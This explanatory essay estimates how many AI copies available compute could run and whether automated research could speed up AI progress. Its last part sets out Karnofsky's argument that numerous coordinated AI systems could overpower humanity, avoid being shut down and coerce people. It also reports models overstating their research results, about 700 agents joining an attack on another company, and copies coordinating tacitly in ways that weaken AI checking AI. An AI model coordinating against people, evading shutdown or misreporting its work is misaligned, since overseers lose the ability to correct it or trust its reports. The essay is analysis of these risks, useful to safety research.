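| Greenblatt | One leading company, about three years after he wrote | Workers who match top human experts | 20,000 |
| Davidson | The chips that trained GPT-4 | Copies of GPT-4 writing ten tokens per second | 300,000 |
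| AI 2027 forecast | 6% of one company's compute in 2027 | Copies running at many times human speed | 300,000 to 600,000 |
| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | Workers, on tasks GPT-5 can do | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Cold Takes | The compute that trains the first human-level AI | Copies running for a year | 300 million |
| Li and Bye | The world's new chips, 2025 to 2027 | Full-time workers, by hours alone | 140 million to 700 million; 8 billion with a cheaper model |

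The biggest source of disagreement is how much computation an AI needs to do an hour of human work. Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* that the first systems to match the best human researchers may need a great deal. If developers reach that level by letting a model compute for as long as they can afford, these systems could be extremely expensive to run, and there would be few copies of them.

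To illustrate this, Greenblatt starts with the roughly $5 billion a year that OpenAI was then spending on compute, or $570,000 an hour. If spending triples each year, it reaches about $15 million an hour after three years. He supposes that a top expert costs $300 an hour, that an equally good AI costs ten times as much, and that an AI can work about four hours for every hour a person works:

$15 million ÷ $300 ÷ 10 × 4 = 20,000 workers

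This is far below the seven million that Denain and colleagues estimated for hardware already in use in 2025, mostly because the two estimates assume different prices for an hour's work. Denain and colleagues estimated that having GPT-5 do an hour of human programming costs $1 to $10, while Greenblatt's expert-level AI costs $3,000 an hour. At $1 to $10, Greenblatt's budget would pay for 6 million to 60 million workers. The estimates are compatible because the lower price is for routine tasks that a model can already do, while Greenblatt's is for the moment when AI first equals the best human researchers. At that moment there could be thousands of expert-level AIs and many millions of weaker ones. Greenblatt points out that running only the weaker ones might be better if finishing more tasks is worth more than finishing harder ones.

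He also thinks the scarcity would be brief. GPT-4o mini came out about a year and a half after GPT-4 and was roughly as capable but about 100 times cheaper, a 20-fold improvement per year. If AI helps speed this up to 50-fold, 20,000 workers would become a million within a year. Greenblatt told a reader that the scarcity might last three months or less. But he thinks even a short period would matter, because by the time expert-level AI was cheap, the money that once bought a single expert-level AI could buy one much better than any human.

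Speed accounts for another part of the disagreement. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, supplied the hardware estimates for AI 2027, a scenario in which a leading company automates its own research during 2027. He expected the company to run 300,000 copies in the first quarter at 230 tokens per second each, and 600,000 in the last quarter at 430. (His summary gives a rounder figure for the end of the year, a million copies at 50 times human speed.) These numbers are small compared with Karnofsky's, but producing the same output at Davidson's ten tokens per second would take about 7 million copies in the first quarter and 26 million in the last. The last-quarter figure uses only 6% of the company's compute, and using all of it would bring the total to more than 400 million.

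An operator can run fewer copies of a model at higher speed, for example to get a few very fast researchers, but the same chips then produce much less in total. On a thousand chips of a kind Dean expects by 2027, a very large model could run as 440,000 copies producing 45 tokens per second each, or as 1,000 copies producing 1,350 each. The slower arrangement produces about 15 times as many tokens altogether. This is because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to compute each new token. One reading is enough for hundreds of copies served together, but a chip serving only a few copies spends most of its time moving data.

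The number of copies also depends on the length of the text, because each copy keeps a record of everything it has read so far, and the chip has to reread that record for every new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the size of this effect for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It assumes that all of these chips run the open model Kimi K2.6.

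| Text the model reads for each 1,000 tokens it writes | Tokens all the chips could write per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

The same model on the same chips produces 40 times as many tokens with short texts as with long ones. At GPT-5's rate of 800,000 to 8 million tokens per working day, that output corresponds to between 5 million and 2 billion workers. An agent working on a large piece of software usually has to read a lot of text, so the lower figures probably apply better to agents that do whole jobs.

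### Why counting agents doesn't work

The number of AI agents in use can be much larger than the number running at any one time, because agents share chips. In early 2026 many software developers began running agents in groups, and the investor Rohit Krishnan predicted that the world would soon have a trillion of them. If the hardware can run 171 million at a time, each of those trillion agents would be active for an average of about an hour and a half a year.

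The examples in Axios' *The bot population bomb* show other problems with a head count. In Gas Town, a system for managing dozens of coding agents at once, the agents monitor one another's work, so a head count includes supervisors as well as agents writing code. OpenClaw is an agent that people usually run on their own computers, but it can pass tasks to larger models such as ChatGPT or Claude. OpenClaw and the model it calls could then be counted as two workers when they are doing one job. Counting accounts is no better, because one customer may ask a question a month while another keeps a hundred sessions busy all day.

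Tokens are a better measure because they track the computation that agents use, but they can also overstate the work done. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI estimates from this that the average employee's AI tools wrote about a million tokens a day. That would be equivalent to four extra full-time colleagues per employee if tokens are converted at the speed of human thinking. The conversion based on software tasks gives 0.125 to 1.25 colleagues. The lower figures are more plausible, since a company whose workforce had effectively quintupled would probably be producing noticeably more.

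In an Epoch AI and Ipsos poll of 1,106 employed American adults, one in five said that AI now did work they had once handed to a colleague or contractor. The poll shows that AI is replacing some human labour, but not how many workers it would take to do the same work.

### How quickly the number could grow

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Suppose that OpenAI's seven million workers of October 2025 increase at the same rate and nothing else changes. To reach eight billion, roughly the number of people alive, they would have to multiply 1,143-fold:

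log₂(1,143) ≈ 10.2 doublings, and 10.2 × 7 months ≈ 71 months

That is just under six years, or around September 2031. By December 2026 the number would have doubled twice, to 28 million. Reaching eight billion takes about eight years from the low end of the interval, 400,000 workers, and less than three from the high end, 300 million. Because growth is exponential, a 750-fold difference in the starting number moves the date by only five and a half years.

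The growth rate matters more. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that capacity for running agents had recently grown 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Better software could add much more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the AI population could grow 25-fold a year, as hardware for running models grows 2.5-fold and the computation needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold. Dean, however, expected the world's AI compute to grow only 2.25-fold a year through 2027.

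| Growth per year | Basis | Years from 7 million to 8 billion | Starting from 400,000 | Starting from 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25-fold | Dean's forecast for compute | 8.7 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| 3.3-fold | Emberson's trend in compute | 5.9 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| 4.6-fold | Li's figure for running agents | 4.6 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| 25-fold | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.2 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

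The 25-fold rate depends mainly on the cost of AI continuing to fall. According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. But users tend to move to better models, which need more computation and use up much of the saving. If the compute needed per AI worker rose 3.3-fold a year, it would cancel out the growth in chips, and the number of workers wouldn't rise.

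These dates are for one company. By January 2026 the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI data reported by the technology site The Decoder. OpenAI was using about 480,000 to run its models. If every AI chip in the world had run GPT-5 in the same way, they would have supported about 220 million workers instead of seven million. Growing from 220 million to eight billion takes a little over five doublings, or about three years at seven months each, which would end in early 2029. Using every chip this way is an optimistic assumption, since many of them train models or do other work, but it brings the date forward by more than two years without any improvement in technology.

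Growth in chips could also slow. The leading developers have been expanding faster than the industry as a whole, partly by taking a larger share of its chips. Once they have most of the chips, they can grow only as fast as manufacturers can make more. Companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, so Epoch AI thinks speeding up production enough to compensate would require dramatic changes in the economy.

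Demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for the number that the world's chips can produce. If that continues, Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to switch to smaller ones. The total number of copies could then keep rising quickly while copies of the most capable models remain scarce.

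## Could copies of AI systems turn steady progress into a sudden rise?

A developer who finishes training a human-level AI could start running huge numbers of copies almost at once. That alone probably wouldn't cause a jump, because most of the new copies would replace copies of a slightly weaker system. But copies could make progress much faster if developers used them for AI research. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping.

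### Replacing slightly worse software

According to what AI Impacts calls the deployment-scaling argument, developing the first human-level AI takes nearly all the effort, and making more takes very little. Soon after the first one is built, there could therefore be a vast number of them, which would look like a jump in the world's total intelligence, especially the intelligence outside human brains.

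The reply is that almost every product takes much more effort to develop than to reproduce. If that were enough to cause jumps, they would be very common. They aren't, because a new product usually replaces a slightly worse one that was also widely copied. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but those computers already had players that were nearly as good.

Suppose a company's chips run ten million copies of a model, and the company switches to a new model that gets 5% more done and costs the same to run. The company still has ten million copies, which together do 5% more work. AI Impacts responds the same way to the version of the argument based on hardware left over from training, because that hardware was already running something.

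This reply fails if the new system is far better than whatever the hardware was doing before. AI Impacts accepts that if someone had produced human-level software when it was writing, copies might have spread quickly to many computers and caused a jump. But software that good would already have been a jump by other measures. AI Impacts therefore concludes that copying can amplify a jump, but finds it hard to see how copying could create one.

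The reply is weaker when the number of available people limits how many copies can do useful work. Suppose each of the ten million copies takes up a tenth of a supervisor's time, and the company has 100,000 supervisors. Only a million copies can do useful work. If the next model is slightly more reliable and so needs no supervision, all ten million can work, and useful output rises tenfold. As with any other missing skill, the rise is sudden only if the need for supervision disappears all at once.

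### When steady growth looks sudden

AI can also transform the economy abruptly while its own growth rate stays the same. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve for years without much effect on world output, because it starts as a small part of the total. A reply to the post, apparently by Christiano, works through a simple case in which AI can do anything people can, so total output is human output plus AI output.

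The table sets human output at a constant 100 and triples AI output every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output takes four years to double and then doubles again in one. AI output triples in the fifth year, as it did in every other year, but by then it is half of the economy.

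Christiano's test counts a takeoff as slow if total output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If AI output tripled each year, the takeoff would be almost exactly on the boundary. If AI output grew 2.5-fold a year, total output would nearly triple in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff would clearly be slow. If AI output grew fourfold a year, total output would rise by only half in those four years, and the takeoff would be fast.

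In the reply, the writer says AI's economic output was already more than tripling each year, but gives several reasons to expect a slower takeoff than that rate suggests. People and AI systems produce more together than they would separately, which brings some of the growth forward. Computers and other equipment take time to build. Some of AI's growth has also come from rapidly rising investment, which can't keep rising at the same rate. The writer put the chance of a fast takeoff at 40% to 50%, up from 30%, but almost all of that was for cases close to the boundary between fast and slow. The writer gave much more abrupt scenarios less than a 10% chance.

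However, a large share of AI systems might work on AI research, while only a small minority of people do. If half of all AI labour went into improving AI, research could speed up noticeably once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions.

### Copies as AI researchers

Suppose AI systems do all the research needed to improve AI software, on a fixed stock of chips. When they double the software's efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many copies, which together do research twice as fast. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more work than the last. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

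The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is 1.2, doubling efficiency requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78. Each doubling therefore needs 1.78 times as much work as the last. Twice as many copies are available to do it, so it takes 1.78 ÷ 2, or 0.89 times as long. In general:

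time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*)

If the first doubling takes six months, the next nine go as follows:

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 months | 38 months |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 87 months | 321 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. That takes just over three years at *r* = 1.2 and almost 27 years at *r* = 0.7.

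Even the fastest row has no discontinuity, because each doubling is only a little quicker than the one before. After 38 months, an observer who had expected a doubling every six months would be 22 months behind, but the gap would have grown gradually. AI Impacts makes the same point about feedback loops in general, though it adds that growth could become so fast that it might as well be a jump from our perspective.

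AI Impacts was also sceptical that the loop would matter much, because positive feedback loops are common and very few of them move fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else. It said it would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models of the loop showed very fast growth.

The calculation above is one such model, and it rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that AI does all of the research, so no remaining human task holds up the rest. Every gain in efficiency goes into running more copies. The returns to research never change, and no one has to wait for experiments or for new models to finish training. Hardware stays fixed, which is the only one of these assumptions that probably makes the estimate of progress too slow.

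The six-month first doubling is also only an example, and its length matters as much as *r*. If full automation cut it to one month, ten doublings would take 10 months instead of 60 at *r* = 1, and under five years instead of 27 years at *r* = 0.7. Research could therefore become extremely fast for a while even if the loop were too weak to sustain itself.

### Estimates of *r* and what could stop the loop

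Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025, in work for the research group Forethought, that fully automating AI research could set off a "software intelligence explosion", a runaway version of this loop that needs no new chips. Forethought's central estimate of *r* was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range is so wide that, by the formula above, ten doublings could take anywhere from 15 months (*r* = 3.6) to about 9,000 years (*r* = 0.4).

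In a follow-up for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden combined this uncertainty with estimates of how much full automation would initially speed up research and how far software could improve. They estimated a chance of about 60% that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a chance of about 20% that it would fit in more than ten.

The most serious objection is that research takes more than researchers. Someone has to test each idea, and tests use chips. Additional copies don't provide any more chips, and they may even take some away from experiments. In a common simplified model, research output is the square root of labour times computing power, so doubling the number of copies raises output by only 41%. The formula then changes to:

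time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ √2

Progress now speeds up only if *r* is more than 2. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 26% longer than the last, and ten of them take about 17 years. This correction applies only if the estimate of *r* didn't already allow for the chip shortage. Forethought tried to allow for it, so halving the effect of its estimate would count the shortage twice.

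Nobody has settled how far researchers can substitute for computing power. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and got opposite answers from two reasonable models. Labour could replace computing power fairly easily in one model, but not in the other, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed to test ideas on the largest AI models. AI researchers might get around this problem by running smaller experiments or choosing them better, and there is now some direct evidence on how well they choose.

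*r* already includes diminishing returns, but *r* itself may fall as researchers use up the easier ideas. The estimates of *r* come from a period when the field was young and growing quickly. If *r* starts at 1.2 and later drops below 1, the time per doubling will shrink for a while and then grow.

The loop must end eventually. At *r* = 1.2, the formula implies an infinite number of doublings within 55 months, which is impossible because every task requires some minimum amount of computation. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Training time could slow the loop well before then. GPT-4 took 115 days to train, longer than the last few doublings in the fastest row of the table. To keep up that pace, developers would have to train new models more quickly or find ways to improve existing ones without starting again.

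### Davidson's model of the years before full automation

The shift from AI doing none of the research to AI doing all of it will take time. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy models the period in between, from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. It assumes AI's ability rises continuously with effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

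Davidson's best guess was that the second kind of AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during that time, and possibly 100-fold. Closing the gap would take 5.7 years at fivefold a year and two years at 100-fold. His median estimate was about three years.

Growth would be this fast partly because companies would have reason to invest much more. AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks could readily add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, while companies were spending roughly $20 billion a year on AI software research. AI would also do more of the research. Davidson expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 by the time it could do 20% of tasks in the economy, and by more as it took on more tasks. In his simulations, this speedup shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

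The result depends heavily on how much compute it takes to train human-level AI. The table shows Davidson's probabilities under his central assumption of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 software, and under a much lower assumption.

| Time from 20% to 100% of tasks | If training takes 10³⁶ FLOP | If training takes 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Less than 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Less than 10 years | 80% | 90% |

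These figures include some chance of a discontinuity. Assuming only continuous progress, Davidson still gave about a 15% chance of a takeoff in under a year. One reason is that the gap could be much smaller than 10,000-fold. Human brains have about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, and training a model three times as large takes only about ten times as much computation. Another reason is that it is hard to automate a fifth of a job when all its parts depend on one another, so AI might not do so until it was nearly able to do the whole job.

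He also gave a 40% chance to a takeoff of more than five years. AI might manage 20% of tasks by being good at a few things, such as memorizing or working without rest, and then need many more years to manage the others. Machines may already do more than 80% of the cognitive work that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, but the methods that replaced farm labour didn't bring us close to replacing everything else.

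The model is less suited to this question because it measures progress against the whole economy. AI may learn to do AI research well before it can do most other jobs, in which case part of the speed-up would happen before Davidson's main measure of takeoff begins. He thought there was only about a 30% chance that AI would go from doing 20% of AI research to doing all of it in under three years.

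### Has AI sped up research at Anthropic?

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half staff at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing around fifteen people and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

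The main public evidence is Anthropic's own capabilities index. Since October 2025, its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Anthropic's released models had seemed to show a single step up at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. But METR also had scores for unreleased Anthropic models, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single step no longer fits the data once those are included. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.) So a company's progress can look like a step to outsiders even when it has been fairly continuous internally.

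The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. In that case, 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's guess that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, although other causes were probably important in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

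Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR's researchers saw that evidence and Anthropic didn't pay for their work, so their judgement deserves some weight. But they found more than one plausible interpretation for much of the hidden evidence.

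Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two, and METR used figures in it to calculate a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

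### Why doubling progress takes far more than double the labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. (Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.) Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the whole speedup has to come from software. To double the overall pace, software must improve three times as fast as before if the two used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if software contributed twice as much as compute.

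Software research needs more than labour, so Cotra squares the required increase, using the same square-root rule as above. She starts from a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about how much of the speed-up is real and due to AI, and gets 4 to 9 times as much research labour. Faster research also uses up good ideas faster, so after several months the increase has to be larger, and she roughly estimates it at tenfold. She compares this to every researcher at the company living through ten days for each day that passes outside, because hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less.

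Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold increase, which is close. However, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, partly because earlier METR research showed that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Another estimate starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher could do. This is a lower bound for models from before July.

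Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. But her own arithmetic also gives a reason the acceleration might not compound. For Anthropic to double its pace again, to four times the original rate, with training compute still growing as before, software would have to improve 5.5 to 7 times as fast as it originally did. That would take 30 to 49 times the original research labour, about five times as much as the first doubling required, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

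A fivefold increase is plausible, because capacity for running agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year and each agent is also getting better. But more agents would help only with the parts of research that agents can do.

### How good is AI at research?

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested the ability to choose good experiments, one of the abilities that matter most when chips are scarce. They created eight open-ended AI research problems. A model or a human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Each attempt could use a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. They recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

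The measure is how much computing time a model saves compared with a human expert. A model that reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours of computing time instead of 40 has a multiplier of two. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of the human experts. The best models' multipliers had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

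This is direct evidence against the idea that a shortage of chips must stop the feedback loop. When the researchers put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the chance that better experimental choices alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. The model's median date for superintelligence moved about a year and a half earlier, to late 2028. The researchers call this substitution naive because it assumes that the trend continues and that the results apply to research at the leading companies.

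In the same tests, when computing time is ignored, the models' final scores doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Models were reaching good results much sooner without getting much further beyond them. That would help a company with many moderately hard problems to solve, but it may not help with a problem that needs a new idea. The tasks also gave quick, clear feedback, and the researchers had already decided which problems were worth solving.

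Models do worse at choosing what to research. Anthropic's TASTE test has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers chose the better one in each pair. Other researchers agree with those choices about 77% of the time, but Claude Fable 5 agreed only 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. Both tests reward agreement with people, so they would also mark down an idea that was better than anything people thought of.

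A more demanding test is whether AI can invent something useful. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published but the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but did not fully solve the problem.

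The study compares models against only one human invention, which other researchers thought was worth copying. Most human attempts at a new method fail too. Even so, the study's result is hard to reconcile with full automation of AI research, which the feedback formula assumes.

None of this contradicts METR's finding. A company can go much faster if AI writes the code, runs the experiments and chooses many of them, even while people still supply the new ideas. The Decoder reports that Anthropic described itself in similar terms in June. It said Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. If AI is bad at those few decisions, the need for people to make them could limit the pace for some time.

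### Is the loop sustaining itself?

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI improvements speed up further AI research with how quickly that research gets harder. The ratio works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When it is above one, the feedback is self-sustaining, and the effect of each improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next instead of fading. Progress can be rapid while the ratio is still below one, so fast progress doesn't show that the feedback has become self-sustaining. The ratio can also pass one before anybody notices an acceleration.

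In September, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) made a rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by multiplying together the strength of each link in the loop, such as how much research speeds up when AI improves and how much AI improves when research speeds up. The result was too low for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seemed to be rising. They published it before METR's assessment, which might have raised their estimate.

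A constant pace, even at twice the old rate, would fit a loop that is still below the threshold. A pace that keeps rising without a matching rise in computing power would be a sign that the loop has passed it. One year of data from a single company, with most of the supporting evidence hidden, isn't enough to tell the two apart.

So far the gains are much smaller than the ten-year jump AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity. A year at 1.9 times the old pace puts Anthropic about 11 months ahead of its earlier trend, and a year at 1.4 times puts it about five months ahead. To get ten years ahead within a year, the company would have to progress at 11 times its old pace. Forethought's estimate of a roughly 20% chance of progress on about that scale applies only once AI can do all of the research.

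## Could AI systems that outnumber people overpower them?

Karnofsky's argument that human-level AI systems could overpower humanity does not require a jump in ability or a runaway research loop, because ordinary growth in computing power could supply enough copies. He assumes that the systems would oppose people and act together, and the argument depends on both assumptions. When he wrote in 2022, there was little evidence on whether copies of a model would act together. More has emerged since, including an incident in July 2026 in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on another company.

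### Karnofsky's argument

The argument in Cold Takes has four premises:

1. AI will reach human level.
2. AI systems will become about as numerous as people, or more so.
3. Their goals will conflict with people's goals.
4. They will be willing and able to act together.

Karnofsky concludes that if all four hold, the AI systems could defeat the rest of the world combined. He uses "defeat" to mean that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he excludes subtle manipulation.

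Earlier writers had mostly reached this conclusion by imagining AI far more intelligent than people. The AI Bostrom imagined could invent decisive weapons and out-plan any human opponent. Karnofsky finds that argument persuasive but doesn't think the conclusion depends on it. He asks us to imagine another planet with about as many people as Earth, all highly skilled and quickly growing in number, who are trying to bring down our civilization over the internet. We would be right to worry even if none of them were geniuses.

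He supports the premise about numbers with his estimate of several hundred million copies. That is far fewer than the eight billion people alive, so he also argues that their number could grow. The copies could earn money to pay for more chips and do research that lets each chip run more copies. He thinks they might end up with an economy at least as big as the human one.

Karnofsky doesn't defend the premises about conflict and joint action in this essay. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then considers what would happen. He is therefore arguing about what AI systems could do, and doesn't estimate how likely they are to try. He thinks that ability is worrying enough, because very few things could end civilization even if they were aimed at doing so.

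### Bodies, off switches and rival owners

Karnofsky argues that AI systems without bodies could still pay, persuade or threaten people to act for them, and that by then their owners may have put them in charge of many robots and weapons. A harder problem is how the AI systems would keep running afterwards, since chips need electricity, and people run the power stations and make the spare parts. One reader of the essay guessed that replacing those people would take at least many thousands of human-shaped robots, and that a million would probably be enough. Another replied that AI systems could get by for decades on existing chips and salvaged machinery. The problem gives AI systems a reason to keep people alive, but it is less of an obstacle to kinds of defeat that leave people alive, since people under forcible control can still run power stations.

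People could also switch off the servers, which Karnofsky accepts would make a takeover harder. However, he expects a large population of AI systems to find a way to secure hardware that people couldn't or wouldn't shut down, especially if the systems helping people look for that hardware were part of the same effort. He calls his detailed scenarios speculative and says the concern doesn't depend on any one of them. But it depends heavily on the premise that the AI systems would act together. If even a few well-placed systems told their owners what the others were doing, people could switch off the servers while that would still work.

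A third objection is that many companies and governments will own AI systems, and these systems will keep one another in check. Karnofsky agrees that a balance of power could stop one ambitious company or country. But if AI systems everywhere had more in common with one another than with their owners, he doesn't think it would help, because the only balance that mattered would be between AI systems and people.

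A critic who debated this with Karnofsky doubted that AI systems with different owners could trust one another. Each owner would probably use other AI systems to inspect its own, while an AI system that wanted to conspire couldn't inspect a rival company's systems at all. The critic also argued that almost anything that helps AI systems trust one another would help people oversee them. If they planned by email, for example, an overseer could read the messages or pretend to be a fellow conspirator. So it is inconsistent to assume that AI systems will solve the problem of trust while people make no progress on it. Karnofsky answered that nobody should take such effective oversight for granted. That is fair, but the critic's point still makes a conspiracy across many owners less likely than one among a single company's copies.

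Numbers alone don't decide conflicts. Small Spanish forces conquered American empires with millions of inhabitants. In many Caribbean colonies, enslaved people greatly outnumbered their owners, but nearly all their revolts failed. The winning side usually had better weapons or organization, and often had allies among its opponents. Karnofsky counts resources as well as numbers, but an AI system that earns a billion dollars for its owner doesn't necessarily control that money. For numbers to matter, the AI copies would have to be able to organize.

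### Is a million copies a million agents?

A million copies of a model can do a million separate pieces of work. They add much less when the task is to think of something new or to notice a mistake, because they all have the same training. A standard formula in statistics gives the number of independent judges that *n* similar ones are worth when they pool their opinions:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

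Here *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two judges. If *ρ* is 0.25, a million judges are equivalent to about four independent ones. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors of different models, based on 15 models from five families. The errors of copies of one model should be more correlated than that, so a million copies might give no better advice on a hard question than three or four independent advisers of the same quality.

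Better models may not be more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

Shared blind spots would be a weakness in a rebellion, since a trap that caught one copy would probably catch the rest. But they also make AI systems worse at guarding one another. Suppose one AI overlooks a dangerous flaw in a piece of work 10% of the time, and so does the AI that checks it. The chance that both overlook it is

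*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is 10%. That comes to 1% if their errors are independent, 3.25% if the correlation is 0.25, and the full 10% if they always make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike* adds that models used as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

Similarity also makes it easier to coordinate without communicating. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things like a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some were rewarded for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and others for giving a different one. When rewarded for matching, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When rewarded for differing, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Pairs of different models showed the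 same pattern more weakly. Copies are therefore better than people at converging on one choice but worse at choosing differently, which they would need to do to divide up work without communicating.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on similar games and found that they often did as well as people or better. They did badly when the obvious answer depended on local culture, and giving them more time to reason didn't help. Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups.

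Players give up nothing by cooperating in these games, so the games don't measure willingness to make sacrifices for one another. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a game in which players must give up points to cooperate. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grows by 60% and the players split it evenly, so each point a player contributes returns 0.8 points to that player and gives 0.8 to the partner. The researchers told four models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that they were playing themselves.

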